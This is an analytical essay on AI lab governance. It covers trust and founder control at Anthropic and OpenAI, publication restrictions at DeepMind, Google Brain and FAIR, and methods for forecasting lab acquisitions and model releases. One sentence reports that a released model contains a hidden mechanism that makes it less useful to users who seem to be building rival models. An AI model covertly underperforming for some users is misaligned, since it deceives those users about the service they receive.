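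Fried and Reiter object that trustees and foundation directors answer only to themselves. Critics usually worry that such guardians will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter worry that the guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and their own mission.

Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller, and several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. Unilever then gave the seller permanent rights to the ice cream in Israel, against the board's wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety. Altman stayed, and most of the directors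 and several safety-minded researchers left.

These examples show that guardians can fail badly, but they don't show how often this happens. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such a sharp conflict between guardians and investors, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades before it broke down. OpenAI's directors may also have failed because they had too little power. If the staff had been willing to stay, investors could not have reversed the decision.

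Anthropic's shareholders can remove the trust, a power Fried calls a kill switch. He told Gioino that he expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly object. This makes the shares safer to buy but weakens the trust when a safety decision is expensive. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* adds that formal powers may not match real ones, as OpenAI's board discovered.

Fried spoke in June, before Anthropic disclosed Founder LLC. If the old thresholds still apply, investors can't use the kill switch without the founders. The trustees can restrain the founders through the board, and the founders can threaten the trustees only with the help of many other shareholders. Ordinary shareholders have little say over either group.

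Removing accountability to shareholders can harm the public as well as investors, and founder control protects a mission only while the founders believe in it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares, which let the company resist activist shareholders for years when they raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times.

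Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens their financial motive to abandon the mission. The pledge doesn't protect against bad judgement, and inside the structure only the trustees have the power to correct that. They have not yet had to use that power in a public dispute. There is probably about a 2% chance that by the end of 2027 they will remove a director, or have one dismiss Amodei, against the founders' wishes.

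## Does belonging to a large firm make a lab publish less?

Google owns Google DeepMind outright, with no founders' special share and no foundation above it, and can set its publication rules. If belonging to a large firm makes a lab secretive, the effect should appear at DeepMind. DeepMind did become more secretive, but only about a decade after Google bought it, and OpenAI, which no firm owned outright, had already become more secretive by then.

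### DeepMind's open years

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million, according to Reuters. DeepMind became famous for its published research, including AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha reported in Sifted. Only Meta and the rest of Google had more impact, so the three most influential publishers of AI research that year were all part of large technology firms.

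Google's money probably helped DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) makes this case, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

DeepMind's founders wanted more independence from Google. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards leaving, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that one proposal was a partial spin-out. Another was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's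 work, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

The 12% figure is for the year after those talks failed. By then Google had controlled DeepMind for eight years, and DeepMind had lost its best chance of escaping that control, but it was still publishing as prominently as almost anyone.

### Tighter rules after ChatGPT

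After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google worried that its own published papers had helped OpenAI. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to release papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* and quoted on Slashdot (2023).

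Dean's staff included Google Brain, which had been part of Google since it began in 2011. Google started to restrict papers two months before it merged Brain with DeepMind. It merged them to avoid falling behind in AI, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023).

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) covers an April 2025 Financial Times report that cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists on the merged lab's publishing rules. DeepMind could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers needed several approvals to publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including ones that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. DeepMind also stopped some papers about weaknesses in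 other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher couldn't imagine Google now releasing its 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. That reply is compatible with the scientists' accounts, since DeepMind can embargo selected papers and still publish many others. Google also still releases open-weight models such as Gemma 4, which it built from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

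Competition explains the embargo better than it explains the blocked comparisons. OpenAI would learn very little from a paper showing that Gemini is worse than ChatGPT, but the paper could put off Gemini's customers.

### The AlphaFold team and Hassabis's new job

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year, including Gemini projects, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Others went to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that for nine years the lab had organised projects around "grand challenges" with concrete goals, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based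 systems to help scientists in many fields.

The break-up of the AlphaFold team is weak evidence of secrecy. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still public, and that many of the staff moves were more than a year old. John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold became famous, wasn't surprised that the lab had moved on from a problem it had largely solved. But an owner can reduce what a lab publishes without banning any papers, by moving scientists off research that anyone can use and onto products, and someone who tracks only the publication rules would miss this.

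On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google disputed that power was moving to its headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

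Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro had by then missed several release dates, so Google was again reorganising the lab when it was behind. It's too early to see any effect on publishing, because under a six-month embargo a strategic paper finished on the day of the reorganisation might not appear until February 2027.

The restrictions may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. It hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to the data company Zeki in Nolan's article on talent. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. But of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep their methods private. Staff mentioned high pay elsewhere, frustration at being behind and the chance to own shares before a company goes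 public. Many of those who left therefore seem to have wanted something other than the freedom to publish.

### Meta's research group

Yann LeCun co-founded FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, in 2013. Like Google Brain, it always belonged to a large firm, and it published openly for about a decade. In 2025, Meta began to require extra review of FAIR's papers before publication, according to The Information. The company also pushed the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. LeCun was upset enough to tell colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist. According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing.

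Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October. Thubron reports in *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave company* that FAIR was among the groups that lost the most jobs, while the unit building Meta's next large models lost none. LeCun announced his departure on 19 November (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

Publication limits were only one of his reasons. In 2026 he said Meta had drawn FAIR into short-term goals and mentioned talk of restricting publications (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). He also thought language models were a dead end for reaching superintelligence, and he disliked his new reporting line to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old with no research background (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

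Mark Zuckerberg approved the open release of Llama 2 after weeks of debate in which LeCun argued for it, and he still controlled Meta when it tightened FAIR's rules and closed its best model. Since ownership stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why the policy changed. Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025 is a more likely trigger, since LeCun says Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved.

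### OpenAI without an owner

OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after Dean's instruction at Google. Not all four groups joined a large firm, and those that did tightened their rules at very different times after joining.

| Research group | Ownership | Tightening | Time since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own researchers | Part of Google from the start | February 2023 | About 3 months |
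| OpenAI | No outright owner, but Microsoft a large investor | March 2023 | 3.5 months |
| DeepMind | Bought by Google in 2014 | In the press by April 2025 | At most 28 months |
| FAIR | Part of Meta from the start | About September 2025 | About 34 months |

The dates suggest that competition explains the secrecy better than ownership does, but competition is a loose explanation. OpenAI was ahead when it stopped sharing details, while Google and Meta were behind, and a theory that predicts secrecy from both leaders and followers is hard to disprove. OpenAI is also an imperfect example of an independent lab, because Microsoft had invested in it since 2019 and sold its models.

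OpenAI also seems to have hesitated to publish research that could embarrass it, as DeepMind did with unflattering comparisons. Four people told Wired that the company had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

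OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team rigorously analyzed both benefits and disruption. According to an internal memo, OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but people expect it to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world (Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*).

In 2026, OpenAI launched a programme to support outside research on AI's economic effects, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Its own economists also kept publishing. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupations, which could broaden their jobs. That finding is fairly welcome to a company that sells AI to employers, so it doesn't settle the dispute. An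 OpenAI study that used the company's own data to show its products were eliminating jobs would be much better evidence against Cunningham's complaint.

### How ownership could still matter

In 2014, Google gained the power to restrict DeepMind's papers, and it may have waited to use that power until it had a reason. If the 2021 talks had made DeepMind independent, it could have refused the restrictions.

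An owner can also have more to lose from a paper than the lab does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a paper puts 0.1% of sales at risk. An independent lab with $1 billion of yearly sales would expect to lose $1 million by publishing it. If the lab belongs to a search company with $200 billion of yearly sales, and chatbots threaten those sales too, the expected loss is $200 million. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, few people thought a paper on language models could endanger Google's search business, so this extra expected loss may have been close to zero.

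But Hoffman's $1 billion wouldn't have paid for many years of training leading models, so an independent DeepMind would probably have had to sell products or find a cloud company to finance it, as OpenAI did. It might then have become secretive at about the same time.

### What a stock-market listing reveals

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish audited accounts and disclose its main risks and who controls it. Anthropic's listing made public its computing contracts, its dependence on cloud partners and the founders' special voting share. When a large firm owns a lab, the public learns much less of this. DeepMind has reported profits since 2020, according to Sifted, but it earns revenue by selling services to the rest of Alphabet, so those profits depend partly on prices Alphabet sets internally.

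The duty to disclose doesn't seem to cover technical facts. Investors need to know whether a model sells, but they can usually judge that without its parameter count. In the 2025 transparency scores from Wan and colleagues, the five companies that were already listed averaged 46 out of 100, against 37 for the eight private ones. IBM accounts for the whole difference, since the other four listed companies (Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 34.

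Financial accounts can still reveal technical facts indirectly. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use helps outsiders better estimate what its training runs cost. If OpenAI publishes a prospectus by the end of 2027, the chance that it discloses the company's total computing commitments is probably above 95%, and the chance that it discloses the size of its best model is below 3%.

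Being listed may also discourage unprofitable research. The Financial Times reported DeepMind's embargo while investors were pressing Google to regain its lead in AI, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). When Dean left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, he told The New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. A listed lab could therefore disclose more about its finances while publishing less of its research.

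### A more convincing comparison

A lab can belong to a large firm for years and publish freely, as DeepMind, Google Brain and FAIR did, and a lab can become secretive without an outright owner, as OpenAI did. Ownership might still make a lab restrict its papers sooner or more strictly once competition increases, but four cases are too few to measure that. Even if two owned labs both turned out to be more secretive than two independent ones, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in six. With four of each, it would do so only one time in 70.

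A better test would compare labs that large firms bought with similar labs that stayed independent, before and after each purchase:

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the shares of important results that the purchased labs published before and after the purchase, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the shares for the independent labs over the same years. Suppose the purchased labs' share fell from 80% to 40% and the independent labs' share fell from 75% to 45%. The purchased labs' share would probably have fallen by 30 percentage points without the purchase, as the independent labs' share did, so the estimated effect of ownership is the remaining 10 points of the 40-point drop.

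A fair comparison would need independent labs that face the same competition as the purchased ones. These are hard to find because large firms tend to buy labs whose research is becoming valuable. Outsiders also don't know how many important results a lab has kept to itself, though they could later make a rough estimate from patents, products and what former staff say.

Researchers who change employers offer a more practical comparison, because their abilities and tastes stay much the same. If Dean and his colleagues publish methods at Discovery Loop that similar researchers at Google have to hold back, ownership will look more important. The comparison will be most useful once Discovery Loop has products to protect.

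## Which methods are used to forecast a lab's ownership and release policy?

Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, have given a 9% chance that two of five leading AI labs will merge by the end of 2027. That number is hard to use without knowing what counts as a merger. A question's wording can change the answer as much as the forecasting method does, so it's best to settle the wording first.

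### Writing the question

Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Partnerships, minority stakes and hiring deals alone "do not necessarily count", but a "merger in all but name" does. Polymarket's *Will Anthropic be acquired before 2027?*, on which people bet real money, covers any buyer, and an announced agreement counts even if the deal later collapses. Even with the same deadline, the two questions would resolve differently for some hypothetical events.

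| Invented event | Anthropic acquired (Polymarket) | Two top labs merge (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys Anthropic | Yes | No, because Nvidia isn't on the list |
| Google agrees to buy Anthropic, but approval is still in doubt at the deadline | Yes | No |
| Google licenses Claude and hires most of Anthropic's staff | Probably no | Possibly, if the author sees a merger in all but name |
| Google's parent company merges with SpaceX, which owns xAI | No | Probably yes |

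The parent-company case is realistic because SpaceX already owns xAI. Their merger ended xAI's independence, but it wouldn't count because SpaceX isn't on the list. If SpaceX merged with Alphabet, xAI and Google DeepMind would have the same owner even though neither had bought the other.

Licence-and-hire deals are hard to classify even when a question's rules look simple. Manifold's *Which AI tech companies will be acquired for more than $1B*, which covered 2025, counted a company only if it was "bought or merged into a larger entity". That seems to exclude licence-and-hire deals. But the author also named Google's "very strange quasi-acquisition" of Character.AI as the biggest AI acquisition of 2024, which suggests that a similar deal in 2025 might have counted.

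Questions about releases have the same problem. After a leak in March 2026 revealed Claude Mythos, Polymarket opened a market, *Claude Mythos released by…?*, on when Anthropic would release it. Under the market's rules, "a closed beta or any form of private access will not suffice", so the limited preview in April didn't count. In June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and kept the name Mythos 5 for the version it offered to selected users. The rules allowed for a different name if Anthropic or credible reporting confirmed that the released model was the leaked one. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Fable 5 a "Mythos-class" model, which doesn't settle whether it is the leaked model.

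A competing contract, Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, required a public model "called Mythos". Under a literal reading, the launch of Fable 5 couldn't satisfy it, however similar the models were. The contract also named OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, although it was about an Anthropic model.

Even a model on general sale may not work equally well for every customer. Fable 5 launched with a hidden mechanism that makes it less useful to people who seem to be building a competing frontier model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic withdrew the model on government orders three days after launch, which led Polymarket (2026) to open another market on when American customers would regain access. They did on 1 July, so "Will Anthropic release Fable 5 by 30 June?" would have resolved as yes, and "Will Fable 5 be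 available on 30 June?" as no.

Rules should also state whether an event has to happen or become public by the deadline. Two traders sued Polymarket over a question on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May but disclosed the sale later, and the question resolved as no. The traders allege that Polymarket added the requirement for public confirmation afterwards, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A question with a year-end deadline could have the same problem if a lab signed a licence-and-hire deal in December and announced it in January.

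Requiring "credible reporting" doesn't always help. In August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, while Business Insider reported that talks were continuing. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) pointed out that each report relied on a single anonymous source.

A staff member then applies the rules at Kalshi, an American betting exchange, while holders of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed Polymarket questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Manifold, the question's author usually decides. Sometimes nobody can give a satisfactory answer, as when Metaculus annulled the 2026 part of RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison's *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (2023).

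Before publishing a question, its writers can test the rules with little effort by inventing five or six borderline events and asking two people to resolve each one from the rules alone. If the two disagree, the rules need more work.

### Base rates and the chance that a lab is absorbed

Suppose the question is whether a given independent lab will be absorbed by a larger firm within two years. A forecaster can start with the base rate, by listing similar labs, counting how many larger firms absorbed, and adding up how long each lab was at risk. One independent lab observed for one year is one lab-year. With *n* events in *T* lab-years, the estimated yearly rate is

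λ = (*n* + 0.5) / *T*

and the probability of absorption within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*t*)

The added half keeps the estimate above zero when no event has occurred yet. The second formula assumes a constant rate, so exp(−λ*t*) is the chance that the lab goes *t* years without being absorbed.

With illustrative counts over 40 lab-years, the definition of absorption nearly doubles the answer.

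| What counts as absorption | Events | Yearly rate | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and mergers | 3 | 0.0875 | 16% |
| Purchases, mergers and licence-and-hire deals | 7 | 0.1875 | 31% |

Some real deals give similar results. Since 2023, Databricks has bought MosaicML and SpaceX has merged with xAI. The Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals bring the total to five. If we keep the invented 40 lab-years, two events give a 12% chance and five give 24%. Neither count includes purchases of small stakes, such as the shares that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought through private placements when Anthropic listed (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

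These five deals were all in the news, so a forecaster is less likely to overlook them than an obscure lab that has stayed independent since 2023. Leaving out such a lab makes *T* too small and the probability too high. The safest approach is to list all the labs that existed on some past date before looking up what happened to any of them.

The other weakness is the small number of events. Three events in 40 lab-years are reasonably compatible with any yearly rate between about 0.02 and 0.20, which gives two-year probabilities from 4% to 33%. The deals also aren't independent. All three licence-and-hire deals happened between March and August 2024, perhaps because each showed other firms that the method worked.

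Restricting the class to leading labs makes it more relevant but even smaller. The 67 forecasters on dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred's *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023) estimated that there would be six. Even if all six had been independent, three years of records would give only 18 lab-years. If nobody had bought any of them, the formula would give a 5% chance that a given lab is bought within two years, all of it from the added half.

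### Adjusting for a particular lab

The base rate describes an average lab in the class, so a forecaster has to adjust it for how a particular lab differs. One way is to multiply the yearly rate by a factor for each important difference. The table uses guessed factors to compare Anthropic with Birch, an invented lab worth $2 billion whose investors hold most of the votes.

| | Birch | Anthropic |
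|---|---|---|
| Starting yearly rate, purchases and mergers only | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |
| Voting control | × 1.3 | × 0.3 |
| Price | × 1.2 | × 0.1 |
| Antitrust review | × 0.9 | × 0.5 |
| Adjusted yearly rate | 0.123 | 0.0013 |
| Chance within two years | 22% | 0.3% |

Birch's investors could accept a good offer even if its founders objected, but a buyer of Anthropic would need the founders' agreement. Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News. No similar company has ever received a bid, so any factor for Anthropic is uncertain.

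Many firms could afford Birch, but Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. Its valuation could change quickly. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, in early October 2026 prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, and a month later some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

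The factor for antitrust review depends on the question's rules. Anthropic's most likely buyers are its suppliers and rivals, so competition authorities might well block a deal. But under Polymarket's rules, a signed agreement counts even if the authorities later block it, so the prospect of review lowers the probability of a yes only by discouraging firms from bidding. A factor of 0.8 might therefore be more reasonable than 0.5.

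Voting control does not protect against a licence-and-hire deal, so a forecaster who counts such deals should estimate their rate separately and leave voting control out of that estimate.

An estimate of 0.3% for Anthropic is probably too low, because if one of the factors is wrong, the others may be too. For example, a collapse in the share price would make Anthropic cheaper, the founders more willing to sell, and regulators more willing to approve a rescue.

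### Scenarios

Scenarios are a way to allow for this. A forecaster describes a few different futures that together cover everything that could happen, gives each one a probability, estimates the chance of the event in each, and adds up the products. For a purchase of Anthropic within two years, the (again illustrative) figures might be:

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Chance of a purchase in it | Contribution |
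|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can keep raising money | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| Its shares collapse and it needs a rescue | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Something stranger, such as a government-arranged merger | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.83% |

This suggests an estimate of about 1%, with most of the risk coming from unlikely scenarios. It also suggests watching Anthropic's share price and ability to borrow more closely than rumours about buyers.

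Scenarios mislead when people make them too specific. Each extra detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. The person who wrote Manifold's question about billion-dollar acquisitions could hardly imagine anyone buying xAI, except perhaps through a merger with Tesla. Elon Musk merged it with SpaceX instead. A broader scenario, in which Musk combines xAI with another of his companies, would have covered both mergers.

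### Extending a trend

Base rates suit events that either happen or don't. For something that changes gradually, such as how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, a forecaster can fit a line to past values and extend it.

A forecast made by extending a trend line can depend a great deal on where the line starts. Raschka's lags at release were 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for K3.1 Pro that November. A line through the first and last points reaches zero in July 2028, while one through the last two gets there in May 2027. Three points are too few to show which line is better, and neither allows for Moonshot running short of chips or withholding its next weights.

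A trend can also reverse. Metaculus compares a team of the best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters, and a score of zero means a tie. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four successive quarters from the middle of 2024. Extending a straight line through those scores gives about −30 for early 2026, but the bots scored −1.25. Four noisy scores on different sets of questions were a poor basis for a forecast, and better models had come out in the meantime.

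In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) extended a different series, based on single models answering questions from a standard prompt. It projected that AI would overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027, and it was right about the direction of the trend.

Before extending a trend, it helps to ask what has been causing it and whether the cause can continue. Refitting the line without the first or last point also helps. If this moves the forecast by a year, the range around it should be at least a year wide.

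### Incentives and early signs

Forecasters can reason from incentives to judge when a trend is likely to break. They identify who makes the decision and what that person or group would gain or lose, then look for something about to change that balance, such as growing profits from selling access.

Incentives usually suggest which way a lab will move, but not when. Google, for instance, waited years before it restricted DeepMind's papers. It's also easy to find an incentive for whatever a company did. Meta's wish to protect its sales explains why it closed its best model, but someone relying on that explanation would have missed its return to open weights four months later. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down in advance which outcomes an explanation rules out.

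Documents can show whether incentives are starting to affect decisions. A stock-market filing reveals how long a lab's money will last, a licence reveals which rivals worry it, and job advertisements may reveal a new product or office before the company announces it. The forecaster should decide beforehand what each document would probably contain if the event were coming, and if it weren't. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the adjustment:

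odds after = odds before × *P*(sign | event coming) / *P*(sign | event not coming)

Calculating how strong the evidence must be to justify changing a forecast makes it easier to notice an overreaction. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that Moonshot will release its next flagship model's weights within 90 days at 85%, then lower it to 50% because Moonshot makes large profits from selling access and has launched the model without giving a date for the weights. That change is right only if Moonshot would be about 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15) as likely to show both signs when planning to withhold the weights as when planning to release them.

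Lawyers list almost every imaginable risk in a company's filings, so a warning that a takeover could fail is almost no evidence that anyone is planning one. In the more informative parts of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz found that the company had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It therefore had no urgent need for a buyer.

Figures a company gives to investors need more caution, because the company wants their money. In October 2026, while raising funds, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue would grow from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers. By early December, revenue was well short of OpenAI's internal plan.

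### A release example

To forecast a release, we can combine how long the lab took in the past with the conditions it has set for release. Suppose we want to forecast whether Anthropic will put a version of its next Mythos model on general sale within 90 days of announcing the restricted one. A version with safeguards counts.

Anthropic took 63 days with Mythos Preview and released public counterparts of Mythos 5 and 5.1 on the same day as the restricted versions. All three lags were under 90 days. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, a formula much like the one for absorption gives

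(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1) = 3.5 / 4 = 88%

Next, the forecaster works out what the company was waiting for before release. Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview said the company had decided against general release because the model was so much more capable, and that its findings would inform the safeguards on later models. The main condition was therefore working safeguards. Anthropic had them by June, when it said they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

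We might give a 96% chance that it can adapt them to the next model in time, a 97% chance that no government order blocks the release for the whole 90 days, and a 97% chance that nothing else does, such as a chip shortage. Multiplying these gives 90%. The two methods agree, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because both rest largely on the same three releases.

In April 2026 the same approach would have given a much lower figure. The closest precedent was GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for 264 days. If that is the average wait and the constant-rate formula holds, the chance of a release within 90 days is 1 − exp(−90/264), or 29%. Anthropic also hadn't yet built the safeguards. A careful forecaster could have said 29% then, since a single precedent from seven years earlier can't support much confidence either way.

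### Platforms and markets

Forecasters can also use other people's judgement. Metaculus collects and scores probabilities, while traders on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 9 cents, the market's implied probability is about 9%. It's worth checking how many people traded and how much they risked before using that figure.

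Traders had bet a total of 489 units of play money on Manifold's merger question. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units, so one newcomer could have bet twice as much as all previous traders combined. A single order from an automated trader was worth 40 units.

Real-money markets don't necessarily attract much more attention. Polymarket's *Anthropic acquired before 2027?*, a second contract on essentially the same event as the first, had drawn 318 traders, but they had traded only about $25,000, or $14 per transaction. It had $1,558 available for new trades, compared with $14,305 on the first, so a single enthusiast could move its price a long way.

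Stale prices can also produce odd forecasts. Solflare's page showed an 87% chance that Anthropic would release Mythos before 1 October, 87% before 1 December and 90% before 1 January. Those figures imply no chance of a first release in October or November and a 3% chance in December. It's hard to believe that anyone held that view, so some of the prices were probably out of date.

Markets are especially unreliable about unlikely events in the distant future, because correcting a price that is too high ties up money for little gain. Suppose the true probability is *p*, the market price is *m*, and traders can earn interest at a yearly rate *r* elsewhere. Betting against the event for *t* years is worth it only if

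(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*) > (1 + *r*)^*t*

If an event has a 1% chance of happening and savings earn 4% a year, betting against it earns more than saving only when its price is above 4.8% on a one-year question, or 8.5% on a two-year question. A price of 8% on a lab being bought within two years could therefore mean that traders think the chance is 8%, or that they think it is 1% but can earn more from interest than from correcting the price. Platforms that pay interest on open bets reduce this problem.

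Most traders prefer other subjects. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, which also notes that many of the most important questions are distant, conditional or hard to resolve. Questions about who will control an AI lab can be all three. A thinly traded price is still worth checking, especially if it is far from one's own estimate, but the comments in which traders explain their reasoning may be more useful.

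### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, we might want the chance that Moonshot keeps its weights closed given that it takes the lead from the American labs:

*P*(closed | lead) = *P*(closed and lead) / *P*(lead)

Platforms usually cancel a conditional question if its condition isn't met. With a 14% chance of Moonshot taking the lead, about six in seven forecasts conditional on that would never be scored, which is one reason few people make them.

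Conditional forecasts can show what people disagree about. In a 2025 pilot, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight AI experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed by 2029. Ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that point. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long tasks changed the estimates much less, because many participants already expected it.

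Forecasters in the same study also interpreted a condition differently. The experts generally assumed that such fast progress implied artificial general intelligence, but the superforecasters were split. Someone forecasting what Moonshot will do "if it takes the lead" should therefore specify on which benchmark, by how much and for how long.

Treating a conditional probability as an effect is a more serious mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Moonshot gets many more advanced chips. The chips would make Moonshot more likely to lead and let it serve more paying customers, which would give it a reason to stop releasing its weights.

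| | Chance of taking the lead | Closed if it leads | Closed if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more chips (20%) | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| No more chips (80%) | 5% | 20% | 10% |

In both rows of this invented example, taking the lead raises the chance of closed weights by 10 percentage points. But the overall chance of closed weights is 49% if Moonshot leads and 15% if it doesn't, and most of that 34-point gap comes from the chips. The 49% is the right figure for a researcher who only wants to know what to expect from a leading Moonshot, while the 10 points are right for an official who wants to know how much taking the lead would itself change Moonshot's policy.

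As a partial remedy, Astral Codex Ten suggests forecasting what the two conditional prices will be just before anyone learns whether the condition has been met. By then traders would know about the chips. The average expected prices in this example are 28% and 18%, which gives the correct difference of 10 points. This remedy fails if something else that traders can't see affects both the lead and the weights.

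### AI forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this forecasting. In Metaculus's comparison for summer 2026, the professional forecasters beat the team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. The difference was not statistically significant: if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

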